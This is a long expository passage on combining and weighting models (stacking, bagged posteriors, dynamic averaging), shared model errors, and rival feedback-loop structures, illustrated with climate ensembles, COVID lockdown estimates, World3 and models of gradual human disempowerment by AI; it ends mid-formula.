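Yao and colleagues illustrate the method with data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1. The eight candidate models have the same variance and means of 1 through 8. Model averaging converges to the model with mean 3, while stacking converges to a mixture. No mixture of these models matches the true distribution, but one with 60% of the mean-3 model and 40% of the mean-4 model has the right mean and a variance of 1.24. Its divergence from the true distribution is about 0.01, compared with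 0.08 for the mean-3 model alone.

Yao and colleagues also tested the effect of duplicating a model. In model averaging, a second copy of the model with mean 4 doubles that model's prior weight, and the averaged forecasts became worse as the number of copies grew. The stacked forecasts did not change, apart from small numerical fluctuations, because a duplicate adds no new mixtures.

Waxman and colleagues adapted stacking to data that arrive one at a time, a method called online stacking. They showed that weighting the models is mathematically the same as choosing an investment portfolio, where each model is a stock and the density it assigns to the next observation is the stock's return. Stacking is then equivalent to finding the best portfolio with fixed proportions, and Bayesian model averaging to finding the best single stock. When they combined 15 regressions that each contained only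 one of the 15 relevant variables, online stacking predicted far better than model averaging. When one of the models was the true one, it did almost as well as model averaging, which is optimal in that case.

Stacking's weakness is that it must learn the weights from data. Yao and colleagues found it unstable in very small samples, and their fast approximation to leave-one-out cross-validation was poor with fewer than five observations per parameter. Seasonal forecasters often have very short records. *On the Design and use of Ensembles of Multi-model Simulations for Forecasting* reports that weights estimated from a small archive of past forecasts did significantly worse than weights from a large one. Forecasts of new cases often suffered because useful models had received zero or near-zero weight.

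Equal weights avoid this problem and are the most common choice for forecasts a few weeks ahead, according to *A barycenter-based approach for the multi-model ensembling of subseasonal forecasts* (2023). In that study, weights fitted to the data brought no significant improvement, possibly because less than ten years of forecasts were available.

#### Bagged posteriors

*Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* (Huggins and Miller, 2020) keeps the Bayesian probabilities but averages them over resampled data. The user draws observations from the dataset at random, with replacement, and calculates each model's posterior probability as if the sample were the real data. The bagged posterior is the average of these probabilities over about 100 repetitions.

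In the coin example, many resampled datasets contain fewer than 500 heads and favour the 0.4 model, which lowers the probability of the 0.6 model from almost 1 to 0.84. Smaller resamples lower it further, to 0.66 when each has 178 tosses.

Huggins and Miller proved that when two models are equally wrong, the usual posterior probability of either model ends up at 0 or 1 with equal chance. The bagged posterior probability is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 if the resamples are as large as the dataset. It converges to one half if the resamples grow fast enough but still become a vanishing fraction of the dataset. In one case where the data moderately favour the better model, the usual posterior overwhelmingly supports the wrong model in about one dataset in 50. The bagged posterior gives the wrong model more than 90% probability in fewer than 7 datasets in 100,000.

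The drawback is that resampling gives somewhat more conservative results than necessary when one of the models is correct. Huggins and Miller recommend resamples of N^0.95 observations from a dataset of N, or N^0.75 if serious misspecification is likely and data are plentiful. For a dataset of 1,000 observations, the resamples would contain 708 and 178 observations respectively.

Bagging delays the choice of a single model but does not look for the best mixture. With enough tosses, the bagged posterior would give the 0.42 model all the weight against the 0.6 model, whereas stacking would give it 56% and predict perfectly. The theory behind bagging also assumes independent observations. For time series, users could resample blocks, as Oelrich and colleagues did, but Huggins and Miller left the theory for that case to future work. Bagging therefore comes with less of a guarantee for a bank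 of filters.

#### Dynamic model averaging

Both of these methods treat old and new observations alike. Raftery, Kárný and Ettler (2010), in *Online Prediction Under Model Uncertainty via Dynamic Model Averaging*, allow the best model to change over time. Before each new observation, their method raises every model's weight to a power α slightly below one and rescales the results, which moves the weights towards equality. It then updates them with Bayes' rule. Apart from a tiny constant that keeps any weight from reaching zero, the log odds of model k against model j after n observations are

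Σ αⁿ⁻ᵗ log B_t

where B_t is the ratio of the two densities for observation t. Raftery and colleagues set α to 0.99, so an observation from 100 steps ago counts about 37% as much as the latest.

Forgetting stops the random walk in the coin example. With equally wrong models and an α of 0.99, the log odds fluctuate around zero with a standard deviation of about 2.9, and the probability of each model is between 0.01 and 0.99 about 89% of the time, however long the record is. But forgetting also discards real evidence. The better model, with 0.42, has average log odds of only 0.74 against the model with 0.6, so the worse model is ahead about 39% of the time, even after a million tosses.

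Raftery and colleagues developed the method for a steel mill that rolls metal strips to a precise thickness. The gauge sits behind the rollers, so each measurement arrives 24 samples late and the operator needs a prediction in the meantime. They compared the best of three existing models with averages over three and over 17 models:

| Forecast | Mean squared error, samples 26–200 | Mean squared error, later samples |
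|---|---|---|
| Best existing model | 77.5 | 20.7 |
| Average of 3 models | 76.1 | 20.7 |
| Average of 17 models | 68.9 | 20.6 |

The larger ensemble helped mainly at the start, when the process was unstable. Raftery and colleagues suggest that simple models carried more weight before there was enough data to estimate the complex ones. Averaging made almost no difference later, but it meant nobody had to know in advance which model was best.

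They also simulated a system that gained an additional influence after 12,000 samples. The correct model had the highest probability 69% of the time before the change and 65% of the time after it, when the correct model included the new influence. Changing weights can therefore reveal a change in the system. But the weights can also be misleading, because each model in this method has its own Kalman filter with coefficients that may drift. A model that lacks a process can keep its weight if its coefficients drift to compensate.

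In tests by Waxman and colleagues, dynamic averaging often beat ordinary model averaging, but a version of stacking that also discounts the past usually did better still. On one robotics dataset, the average log scores were 0.61 for ordinary averaging, 0.69 for dynamic averaging and 0.73 for discounted stacking. The best fixed weights, chosen with hindsight, scored 0.66. Waxman and colleagues recommend ordinary averaging only when the set of models is known to contain the true one. They consider dynamic averaging usually viable under extreme change and otherwise prefer stacking.

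### Errors that models share

All four methods can only redistribute weight among the available models. Suppose the two models of the coin predict probabilities of 0.4 and 0.42, both too low. Every mixture of them predicts a probability between these values, so stacking gives all the weight to the second model and the forecast is still too low. Model averaging does the same. Yang and Zhu note that the erratic behaviour disappears when both models err in the same direction, because the less wrong model is consistently favoured. Resampling the data would therefore show a stable result without revealing the shared error.

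A short formula shows how much such an error matters. Suppose each of N models makes an error with variance σ² and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. The error of the ensemble average then has the variance

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

The second term shrinks as the ensemble grows, but the first doesn't. Independent models would achieve the same variance with only

N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

members, which is the effective number of models:

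| Correlation between errors | Effective number for 20 models | Limit with unlimited models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.3, twenty models count as three, and no number of further models of the same kind would count as four.

The disagreement between models doesn't show how much error they share. Suppose twenty models each typically err by one degree, and the correlation between their errors is 0.3. The shared part of the error moves all the forecasts together, so their spread reflects only the remaining 70% of the variance and is about 0.84 degrees. Someone who assumed the models were independent would divide this by the square root of 20 and report an uncertainty of 0.19 degrees for the average. The actual uncertainty is 0.58 degrees, about three times as large.

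#### Families of climate models

Climate projections for the coming century usually draw on many models, partly because researchers expect the models to provide independent estimates. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019), in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, question this expectation because research groups share literature, ideas about how to represent processes, simplified formulas for small-scale physics, and evaluation data.

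Some of the dependence between models is visible in their code. *Climate Model Code Genealogy and Its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity* (Kuma, 2023) sorts climate models into 12 main families by the ancestry of their atmospheric physics code. Eos, a magazine for earth scientists, reports that the family tree covers 167 models, of which 114 took part in three rounds of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), the main international comparison. Models from the same family often have similar climate properties.

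The families differ greatly in size. In a draft supplement to the study, Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022) count 3 model runs from the largest listed family, CCM, in the third round of CMIP, 17 in the fifth and 32 in the sixth. If every run has equal weight, a family gains influence whenever someone adapts its code.

One remedy is to divide the weight first among families of models, then among the models in each family. Kuma found that this weighting partly reconciled the fifth and sixth rounds' estimates of climate sensitivity and of how clouds respond to warming. At least part of the difference between the rounds therefore came from which families were represented and how often. Weighting by family does not correct errors that all families share, such as those that arise when every group omits the same process or relies on the same faulty measurements.

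Shared code is also only one sign of dependence. Two groups can write separate programs from the same textbook, and two models with common code can differ in the part that matters for a given forecast. Abramowitz (2018), in *Qualitative Differences in Attempts to Account for Climate Model Dependence*, said that the field had no agreed measure of independence and that explicit attempts to account for dependence were extremely rare. The correlation ρ in the formula is therefore usually unknown. Researchers can estimate it from past errors, but calibrating models to the same record makes them agree on that record whether or not they would agree under new conditions. If twenty models all omit the system's inflow, calibration near x = 10 will give them all an a of about 1.0.

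### What agreement and disagreement show

Agreement among models is stronger evidence when the models would be less likely to agree if they were wrong. Suppose five models predict that a quantity will rise, and each is right about such questions 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, each prediction multiplies the odds of a rise by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and all five together multiply them by about 1,000.

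Suppose there is a 10% chance that a shared fault makes all the models predict a rise whatever happens. The probability that they all predict a rise is then at least 0.1 even if the quantity is going to fall, and at most 1 if it is going to rise. Their agreement can therefore multiply the odds of a rise by at most 10, however many models there are. *How to avoid overconfidence in climate model ensembles*, a brief from Australia's ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes, also says that whether agreement is a sign of robustness depends on the models' independence. Agreement is more convincing when the models represent the disputed process differently or rely on different data about it.

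An ensemble of related models can still be useful. In the example with a correlation of 0.3, averaging reduced the typical error from 1 degree to 0.58 without any new measurements. The steel mill's operators also no longer had to commit to one model before they had the data to choose.

Disagreement between models is often more informative than agreement, because it is informative even when the models are not independent. If two models make incompatible predictions about the same event, at least one is wrong, however much code they share. For example, the models with and without an inflow match the same record near x = 10 but disagree about what happens when the inflow stops. Neither filter's stated uncertainty would have revealed this disagreement. A modeller can also use it to decide what to measure next, since briefly interrupting the inflow would resolve it. The same reasoning supports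 running models with rival feedback loops side by side when people disagree about how AI affects human influence.

However, the error can be larger than the gap between the models, because reality may lie outside the range of their predictions. For example, if two models predict that a fair coin will land heads with probability 0.4 and 0.42, they differ by only 0.02, but both are too low by at least 0.08. A wide spread is good evidence that the equations are uncertain, but the spread may be narrow only because the models share an assumption.

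## Feedback loops that fit the same record

A model's feedback structure specifies which quantities affect which others, and whether the loops they form reinforce or counteract change. In a reinforcing loop, a change leads to more change in the same direction, as when infected people infect others. In a balancing loop, a change sets off a response that opposes it, as when rising deaths make people avoid each other.

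Models with different feedback loops can fit the same record, because a loop may have had little effect during the period the record covers. Leaving out a loop can still change the model's end state, and with it the model's response to an intervention, whereas a wrong coefficient often changes only how fast the model reaches its end state.

### A share that stops at 0.3 or at 1

Let x be the share of firms that use a new technology. Users persuade other firms to adopt it, which is a reinforcing loop, and growth slows as potential users run out, which is a balancing loop. A standard equation for this is

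dx/dt = r x (1 − x/K)

where r is the initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. Suppose r is 0.5 a year. If it were 0.4, the share would still end at K, only later.

Now suppose that growth really stops at 0.3 but the model has a ceiling of 1. The model then lacks a balancing loop, because

0.5x(1 − x/0.3) = 0.5x(1 − x) − 1.17x²

The last term could represent opposition that builds up as the technology spreads. To match the real growth at a given x, the model's rate ρ must satisfy

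ρx(1 − x) = 0.5x(1 − x/0.3)

which gives ρ = 0.5(1 − x/0.3)/(1 − x). In the mirrored case, growth really continues to 1 but the model has a ceiling of 0.3, and the same step gives ρ = 0.5(1 − x)/(1 − x/0.3). The table shows both rates, with forecasts that use the rate fitted at that moment:

| Share now | Rate if the true ceiling is 0.3 and the model's is 1 | Share in ten years, forecast / actual | Rate if the true ceiling is 1 and the model's is 0.3 | Share in ten years, forecast / actual |
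|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.476 | 0.70 / 0.27 | 0.525 | 0.28 / 0.75 |
| 0.08 | 0.399 | 0.82 / 0.29 | 0.627 | 0.30 / 0.93 |
| 0.15 | 0.294 | 0.77 / 0.30 | 0.850 | 0.30 / 0.96 |

Refitting changes the rate a good deal but never the end state. With a ceiling of 1, any positive rate makes x grow until it reaches 1, so every forecast ends there. In the mirrored case, every forecast ends at 0.3.

The structural error is hard to detect in short forecasts. From a share of 0.15, the forecast for the next month is accurate to within 0.0001 in both cases. After a year, the model that lacks the loop predicts a share of 0.191, while the actual share is 0.187.

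A filter that lets the rate vary over time hides the difference between the two models. If the true ceiling is 0.3, the share takes 5.3 years to rise from 0.02 to 0.15, so the fitted rate has to fall by only about 0.003 a month. In the mirrored case, it has to rise by about 0.006 a month. A filter that allows typical changes of 0.02 a month can easily follow either drift, so its innovations stay small. If the rate may follow any path, the two models can fit any record that stays below 0.3 equally well. The drift in the fitted rate remains visible, but a real change in the rate could also produce it.

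Beck's stricter test, which holds the rate constant, does not help early on. If the true ceiling is 0.3, a model with a ceiling of 1 and a constant rate of 0.445 stays within 0.0015 of the real share as it grows from 0.02 to 0.08. Few surveys of firms are precise enough to detect that difference. If the record continues to 0.15, the constant rate that matches both ends misses by about 0.007 halfway through. Estimating the ceiling K along with the rate has the same problem, because the data barely constrain K until growth has clearly slowed.

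The missing loop also distorts the predicted effect of an intervention. Once the share has settled at 0.3, the model with a ceiling of 1 fits the record with a rate of zero. If a temporary ban then cuts the share to 0.2, this model predicts that the share will stay there after the ban ends. In reality, the share recovers to 0.23 within a year and to 0.29 in a little over five years.

### Lockdowns and voluntary caution

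In spring 2020, deaths from COVID-19 in Europe rose steeply and then fell. Governments had restricted contact between people, many people had voluntarily become more careful, and some had become immune. Any of these changes could slow an epidemic, but they called for different policies.

Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, used deaths in 11 countries up to 4 May to estimate the effect of government measures. They worked backwards from deaths to infections several weeks earlier, and from infections to the reproduction number R, the average number of people each infected person infects. In their model, R changes only when a government introduces a measure, and changes immediately. Each measure has the same proportional effect in every country, but the last measure in each country also has an effect specific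 to that country. The model does not include people becoming more careful as deaths rise.

On average, R fell from about 3.8 to 0.66. In the model, lockdown reduced R by 81% (95% interval 75% to 87%). The other measures came too close together for their effects to be estimated separately.

If people had already become more careful, this model could attribute the resulting fall in R only to the measures. Suppose that caution alone had halved R to 1.9 before lockdown. Lockdown would then have needed to cut R by 65% to reach 0.66. A gradual fall in R is hard to tell from a sudden one using data on deaths, because deaths follow infection by about three weeks on average and the delay varies from person to person.

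The missing loop matters even more for the study's best-known estimate. Flaxman and colleagues compared the fitted model with one in which R stayed at its initial value, and estimated that the measures had averted 3.1 million deaths. They acknowledged that R would have fallen somewhat without government action, which makes the estimate too high. They also noted that overwhelmed hospitals would have raised the death rate, which makes it too low. The interval of 2.8 to 3.5 million accounts for neither effect.

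#### Critics and a reply

Critics fitted the same countries' deaths with a model in which R depends on people's mobility, measured from phone data, rather than on the dates of government measures. Its curves for daily deaths looked much like the original model's. But in the mobility model, R was already below 1 at the start of lockdown in four of the ten countries that had one, so lockdown could not have brought it below 1 there. The mobility model also fitted better by standard criteria, although it included a weekly random term that could account for whatever mobility did not explain.

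R fell below 1 in Sweden without a lockdown, which raised a further doubt. When critics reran the original code, it attributed a 71% reduction in R to a ban on public events in Sweden, but a reduction of less than 2% to the same ban in the other ten countries. The estimates could differ this much because the model let the effect of the last measure vary by country. It seems to have assigned most of the fall in R to whichever measure came last, which in most countries was lockdown.

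Members of the original team returned to the question in *Semi-Mechanistic Bayesian modeling of COVID-19 with Renewal Processes* (Bhatt, Ferguson and colleagues, 2022). They first estimated R in each country as a random walk, without using the dates of any measures, then tried to explain the estimates with the measures, mobility or both. Mobility alone did far worse than the combination, by 566 points (standard error 49) on a logarithmic scale of predictive fit. The measures alone did about as well as the combination, and lockdown again had the largest effect.

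This is evidence against mobility as the whole explanation, but it does not rule out voluntary caution, because people can keep their distance or wear masks without travelling less. Mobility and the measures also had a correlation above 85%, and the regression did not represent how one causes the other. Bhatt and colleagues estimated that lockdown reduced R by 18% through its effect on mobility, far less than its total effect.

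They also tested the method on simulated epidemics, and it recovered the true effects even when an extra measure was missing from the model. But the missing measure began on a random date. In real epidemics, people become more cautious as deaths rise, which is also when governments act, so the effect of caution is much harder to separate from the effects of government measures.

Other data support an important role for lockdowns. *Estimation and worldwide monitoring of the effective reproductive number of SARS-CoV-2* used reported cases, which follow infection sooner than deaths do, and found that R was still significantly above 1 before lockdown in 15 of the 19 European countries that imposed one. This contradicts the claim that the epidemic was generally under control before lockdown, but it does not show how far R would have fallen without a lockdown.

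#### Immunity as a rival explanation

The same deaths can also fit a model in which the virus runs out of people to infect. Bhatt and colleagues report that the posterior can have two peaks if the modeller doesn't fix an appropriate infection fatality ratio, the share of infected people who die. One peak corresponds to transmission falling because of the measures, and the other to it falling because of immunity.

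Daily deaths alone could not show which explanation was right, but the two imply very different numbers of infections. Flaxman and colleagues estimated that 3.2% to 4.0% of the population had caught the virus by early May, while immunity would have needed to reach about 70% to stop its spread. Immunity could explain the fall only if there had been nearly twenty times as many infections for the same number of deaths. Antibody surveys can check this directly, and a large one in Spain closely matched the lower estimate.

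### Forecasts with and without a behavioural loop

COVID-19 forecasters faced the same choice of feedback loops. According to *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models*, many transmission-based models substantially overestimated how fast transmission would grow, probably because people and governments respond when conditions get worse.

In *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022) studied how much such a response improves forecasts. They began with 490,210 forecasts of weekly US deaths, which 61 models made between April 2020 and March 2021 for up to 20 weeks ahead. Models that represented transmission and reset their state to recent data before forecasting were the most accurate on average. Because these models differed in many other ways, the researchers then built their own simple model and removed one feature at a time.

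Their model, SEIRb, divides the population into people who are susceptible, exposed, infectious or removed. Its behavioural loop makes the transmission rate β depend on recent deaths:

β = β₀w / (1 + αf)^γ

Here β₀ is the rate without any response, w is the effect of the weather, and f is the perceived risk of death, which follows the actual death rate with a delay. The parameters α and γ set the strength of the response. Perceived risk can rise and fall at different speeds, since people may take precautions faster than they abandon them.

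Rahmandad and colleagues refitted each version before each of 46 forecast dates, separately for 53 states and territories. The full model outperformed the median of all the models' forecasts, a difficult benchmark. Without the behavioural loop, it did much worse than that median and worse than most individual models, even though its remaining parameters were free to compensate. Resetting the state, as a filter does, improved the starting point and helped for up to about eight weeks, but it did not make up for the missing loop.

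The loop changes where the epidemic tends to go. When R is above 1, deaths rise, people take precautions and R falls. When R is below 1, deaths fall, people relax and R rises. Ignoring the weather and immunity, the epidemic settles where R equals 1. If R₀ is the reproduction number without any response, this happens when

αf = R₀^(1/γ) − 1

With γ = 1 and an R₀ of 3.8, αf is 2.8. If better ventilation halves R₀ to 1.9, αf falls to 0.9, so deaths fall by about two thirds, but R returns to 1 as people relax. In a model without the loop, R stays at 1.9 until immunity slows the spread.

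This tendency towards an R of 1 may also explain why a crude forecast, which assumed that future deaths would equal the latest figure, beat many of the 61 models. When R is near 1, deaths change little from week to week. A forecaster who judged models only by accuracy could have chosen this forecast without learning anything about the feedback loop that pushes R towards 1.

SEIRb has the advantage of hindsight, as its designers acknowledge. The states' epidemics were also related, so a model could score well in many of them by being right about a single national wave. The test ended before vaccination and the Delta variant changed the course of the epidemic.

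The formula's success also does not settle the dispute over lockdowns, because it combines voluntary caution and government measures in one response to deaths. To predict what would happen without lockdowns, a modeller would have to separate the two, and the total effect on deaths does not determine how much each contributed.

### Refitting a model of the world

World3 is a simulation of the world economy and environment that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built for *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a study for the Club of Rome. In the model, population and industrial capital grow through reinforcing loops until pollution and limits on farmland and resources counteract the growth. In the best-known scenario, "business as usual", industry and population grow past what resources can sustain and then collapse.

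Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, refitted a 2005 version of the World3 model to eight data series, most of them covering 50 years. They tried a range of values for each of 35 parameters in turn and kept the value that reduced the total error most. They then repeated the search from the improved values. They started from a second scenario, BAU2, which assumes twice the initial resources and collapses because of pollution instead of resource depletion.

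| Error | Business as usual | BAU2 | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted total | 0.332 | 0.347 | 0.272 |
| Industrial output | 0.806 | 1.546 | 0.474 |
| Pollution | 0.675 | 0.387 | 0.337 |
| Food per person | 1.059 | 0.991 | 1.108 |
| Human welfare | 0.089 | 0.112 | 0.178 |

The total error fell by 18% from business as usual, but the fits to food and human welfare got worse. Some of the new parameter values are hard to believe. The fraction of people who participate in the labour force rose from 0.75 to 1.02, which would mean more workers than people available to work. The delay before persistent pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to 116. Nebel and colleagues suggest that the shift in the pollution curve may come from using carbon dioxide concentration to represent all pollution. If so, the longer delay compensates for a poor observation equation.

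The recalibrated model still collapses, with some peaks higher and later. Versions that started from other values or weighted the data differently ended up with different parameters but also collapsed, so the collapse does not depend on one particular set of parameter values. These results are weaker evidence that the real world has the feedback loops that produce the collapse, because every version contained the same loops. Similarly, refitting the growth rate of a model with a fixed ceiling of 0.3 does not change its end state.

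The comparison has some value because World3 can produce a stable world under other assumptions about technology and policy. But the record barely distinguishes between some very different futures. The errors of the two business-as-usual scenarios differ by only 0.016, although growth ends through a shortage of resources in one and through pollution in the other. An earlier comparison, *Update to limits to growth*, found the closest matches in BAU2 and in a scenario where technology postpones the collapse until late in the century. Nebel and colleagues could not determine whether resources or pollution would end growth, and they had the least suitable data for those two sectors.

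World3 keeps its relationships constant, but people would probably reorganise the economy during a collapse. Nebel and colleagues therefore consider the model valid only while its main quantities are still rising. The timing of the collapse is also uncertain. The recalibrated model places it between 2024 and 2030, but *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, a blog post, points out that vehicle production since 2023 has not followed the predicted decline in industrial output. This is a limited test of the prediction, because vehicles are only one part of industrial output.

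More sophisticated calibration doesn't remove the problem. Karpovich (2023), in *Ensemble Kalman Inverse Parameter Estimation for Human and Nature Dynamics Two*, fitted a model of population, energy and inequality with a method related to the ensemble Kalman filter. The ensemble projects that current policies may lead to a population collapse by 2200. Karpovich first recovered the parameters of an earlier version of the model in a twin experiment, but this tested the algorithm and not the model's feedback loops, which are the same in every member of the ensemble.

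### Data that separate loops

A short disturbance may reveal more about feedback loops than a long record of steady growth. At a share of 0.15, the technology with a true ceiling of 0.3 grows by 25% a year, and the model with a ceiling of 1 and a rate of 0.294 predicts exactly the same growth. Suppose a subsidy quickly raises the share to 0.25 and then ends. Growth falls to 8% a year if the ceiling is 0.3, but the model with a ceiling of 1 predicts 22%. The test works only if the subsidy changes the share and nothing else. If it also makes firms more enthusiastic about the technology, the growth rate changes too, which is the problem the Lucas critique describes.

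A reversal also helps separate an effect of the share from a change over time. If the share falls back to 0.08, growth should return to 37% a year under the true ceiling of 0.3, whereas the model with a ceiling of 1 predicts 27% if its rate stays at 0.294. The end of a lockdown provides a similar test in an epidemic. If R rises quickly, the lockdown was probably holding it down. A slow rise would suggest that caution or immunity also mattered, but it does not show that the lockdown had no effect, because people may stay careful for months afterward.

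Comparing regions can provide the same information without the wait. Suppose two regions have the same initial growth rate of 0.5, and shares of 0.05 and 0.25. With a ceiling of 0.3, the first region grows five times as fast as the second in percentage terms, but with a ceiling of 1, only 1.3 times as fast. A trend over time cannot explain that difference, but the regions may differ in other ways, such as the size of their firms.

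A common remedy is to compare changes instead of levels, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose R falls from 3 to 1 in a state that issues a stay-at-home order, and from 3 to 1.5 over the same weeks in a state that doesn't. A before-and-after comparison gives an estimated reduction of 67% from the order. Comparing the two states gives 33%, assuming R would otherwise have changed equally in both. *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* applied several methods to data from the United States and found that those without a comparison group tended to overestimate the effects of interventions, because people changed their behaviour voluntarily at the same time. Difference-in-differences cannot remove the effects of caution that spreads between states, for example through national news.

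Researchers can measure one link directly instead of inferring it from the behaviour of the whole system. They could survey firms without the technology about whether anything prevents them from adopting it, which would provide evidence about the ceiling long before growth slows. For epidemics, they can count people's daily contacts or test their blood for antibodies. One contribution to a 2025 discussion of the statistical response to COVID-19 argued that the claim that infections peaked before lockdown is too strong to rest on deaths alone, and that researchers should test it against mobility, antibody and health-service data.

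In the same discussion, Whitehouse, Rimella and Whiteley (2025) note that what modellers can learn depends on whether they have individual test results or only totals. Different processes can produce the same totals in a large population, and collecting more totals would not distinguish between them.

Direct measurements also limit compensation in other parts of a model. Labour statistics, for example, would rule out a participation rate of 1.02 in World3. If the modellers fixed that parameter at a measured value, the fit might get worse, but the series that no longer matched would help them find the faulty part of the model.

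## Models of AI-driven disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation. Researchers have begun to write equations for this process, but they disagree about which feedback loops to include, and the available data are of little help in deciding.

### Loops between economy, culture and state

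*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people fairly well partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers, who spend their wages as consumers. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. Ideas have needed people to spread them, so a culture that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI does this work better or more cheaply, the dependence ends, and strikes, boycotts and protests lose much of their force. Nobody has to intend this outcome, because each company or government that replaces people gains an advantage over those that don't.

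In their account, each of the three systems influences the other two:

| From | To | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | State | Lobbying, campaign donations |
| State | Economy | Regulation, taxes, property rights |
| Economy | Culture | Advertising, ownership of media |
| Culture | Economy | Consumer choices, attitudes to work |
| State | Culture | School curricula, censorship, arts funding |
| Culture | State | Voting, public pressure |

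Some of these links form reinforcing loops. Companies that profit from AI can lobby for looser rules, which raise their profits and let them lobby more. Another loop operates within the economy, where workers and firms that expect a task to be automated invest less in the skills for it, which makes automating it more attractive.

The same links can slow AI down. For example, voters can demand regulation, and stigma can make it hard for an industry to hire. The table therefore does not show whether the loops are reinforcing or balancing.

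In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this account and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh include only feedback that reinforces the risk. People who lose work or autonomy may organise, as the Luddites did against power looms in 1811 and 1812 and as Hollywood writers did in 2023 to win rules on AI. People whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry may organise to defend it. Conflict between these groups could slow or reverse the spread of AI, and its outcome could differ between the United States, the European Union and China.

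The objection is too strong as a description of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, which has a section on whether the economy, culture and the state could keep one another in check. They argue that AI would weaken these checks. A state that supports citizens with taxes on AI profits may protect them from poverty, but it no longer depends on their taxes and has less reason to listen to them. Automated surveillance and policing could also make protest and revolution ineffective. Jedlička thinks the paper treats conflict too briefly, but concedes that some paths may still end in disempowerment.

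Both sides therefore accept that people would resist, and disagree about whether resistance would remain effective. A small equation shows how much depends on this. Let x be the share of decisions left to AI, and suppose that

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[0.5 − c x(1 − x)]

The term with c represents resistance, which requires both something to resist (x) and people with enough influence to resist it (1 − x). If c is 2.4, the share rises to 0.30 and stops. If c is 1.9, resistance only slows the rise, and the share approaches 1. But at a share of 0.05, the share grows 37% a year in the first case and 39% in the second, so early data would hardly distinguish them.

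Other accounts give disempowerment different starting points. *Memetic Capture* (2026) starts with culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, blames governments' tendency to prioritize visible crises over slow, hidden risks. *Near critical interior dynamics in a model of state society interaction* (2026) instead describes state and society as competing powers that may reach a balance.

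Sahoo's model shows how an equation can decide the outcome in advance. If C is the human capacity to contest AI decisions and D the share of decisions delegated to AI, then

C(t+1) = C(t)[1 − δD(t) − αu(t)]

where u is 1 when the capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. No term raises C, so capacity can only fall or stay level. Sahoo tried three pairs of values for δ and α, and capacity fell below the threshold for recovery after 8 to 12 years with the fastest erosion and after 40 to 50 with the slowest. Sahoo takes the common endpoint as a sign of robustness. But changing the rates could not have tested the endpoint, because every version lacked a way to recover.

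### A model of capability and delegation

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, go further than most by fitting part of their model to data. Their model tracks human capability H and the share D of tasks delegated to AI, both between 0 and 1:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D)

People's capability H grows at a rate α through the tasks they still do themselves and shrinks at a rate β through the tasks they delegate. The small constant ε lets them relearn a skill from almost nothing. In the second equation, people delegate more when the capability of AI, K, exceeds H. They also delegate more when others do, and δ sets how strongly others influence them.

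The equations form a reinforcing loop. Delegation reduces practice, so capability falls, which makes delegation more attractive. The model has no term for people who notice the loss and deliberately practise more, although such policies are studied by adding them from outside the model.

#### The threshold near 0.85

Park and colleagues report that capability collapses once K passes about 0.85. This figure comes from simulations of 100 people over 200 time steps, with random variation and occasional AI failures. Average capability ended at 0.59 when K was 0.85 and at 0.16 when K was 0.90.

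They chose the constants in these simulations instead of estimating them together from data:

| Constant | Value in the simulations | Estimate from school tests |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate α | 0.05 | 0.013 |
| Forgetting rate β | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| Response to AI's advantage γ | 0.5 | None |
| Social pressure δ | 0.5 | None |
| Relearning constant ε | 0.01 | None |
| Scope of AI | 0.7 | None |

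Scope, the share of tasks that AI can do, affects the simulations but does not appear in the two equations. When Park and colleagues varied the constants one at a time, the threshold stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92. This shows how stable the threshold is within this set of loops, but not whether the loops are right.

Without random variation, full capability with no delegation remains a stable state for every K below 1. Full dependence is also stable, so the starting point determines where the system ends up. Park and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to random variation that pushes people towards dependence, but the starting point alone can produce a similar effect. The simulated people start with a capability of about 0.8 and delegation of about 0.1. From there, the two equations with the same constants and no randomness lead to full capability if K is 0.70 and to dependence if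 K is 0.80. The threshold therefore depends on the starting point as well as on AI's capability.

The paper measures K by dividing AI scores on four professional benchmarks by human experts' scores. GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023, and a model released two years later reached 0.96. If the threshold and the measure were both right, people would already be on the path to dependence in the areas tested. Park and colleagues caution that benchmarks may overstate real-world competence and call the threshold a hypothesis.

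### What the school tests show

The data come from PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. The average mathematics score in OECD countries, which are mostly wealthy, fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022. Park and colleagues fitted their first equation to the seven averages from this period, using the spread of smartphones and mobile internet for D.

They compared the result with a straight line, exponential decay and logistic decay, using the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

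AIC = 2k − 2 log L

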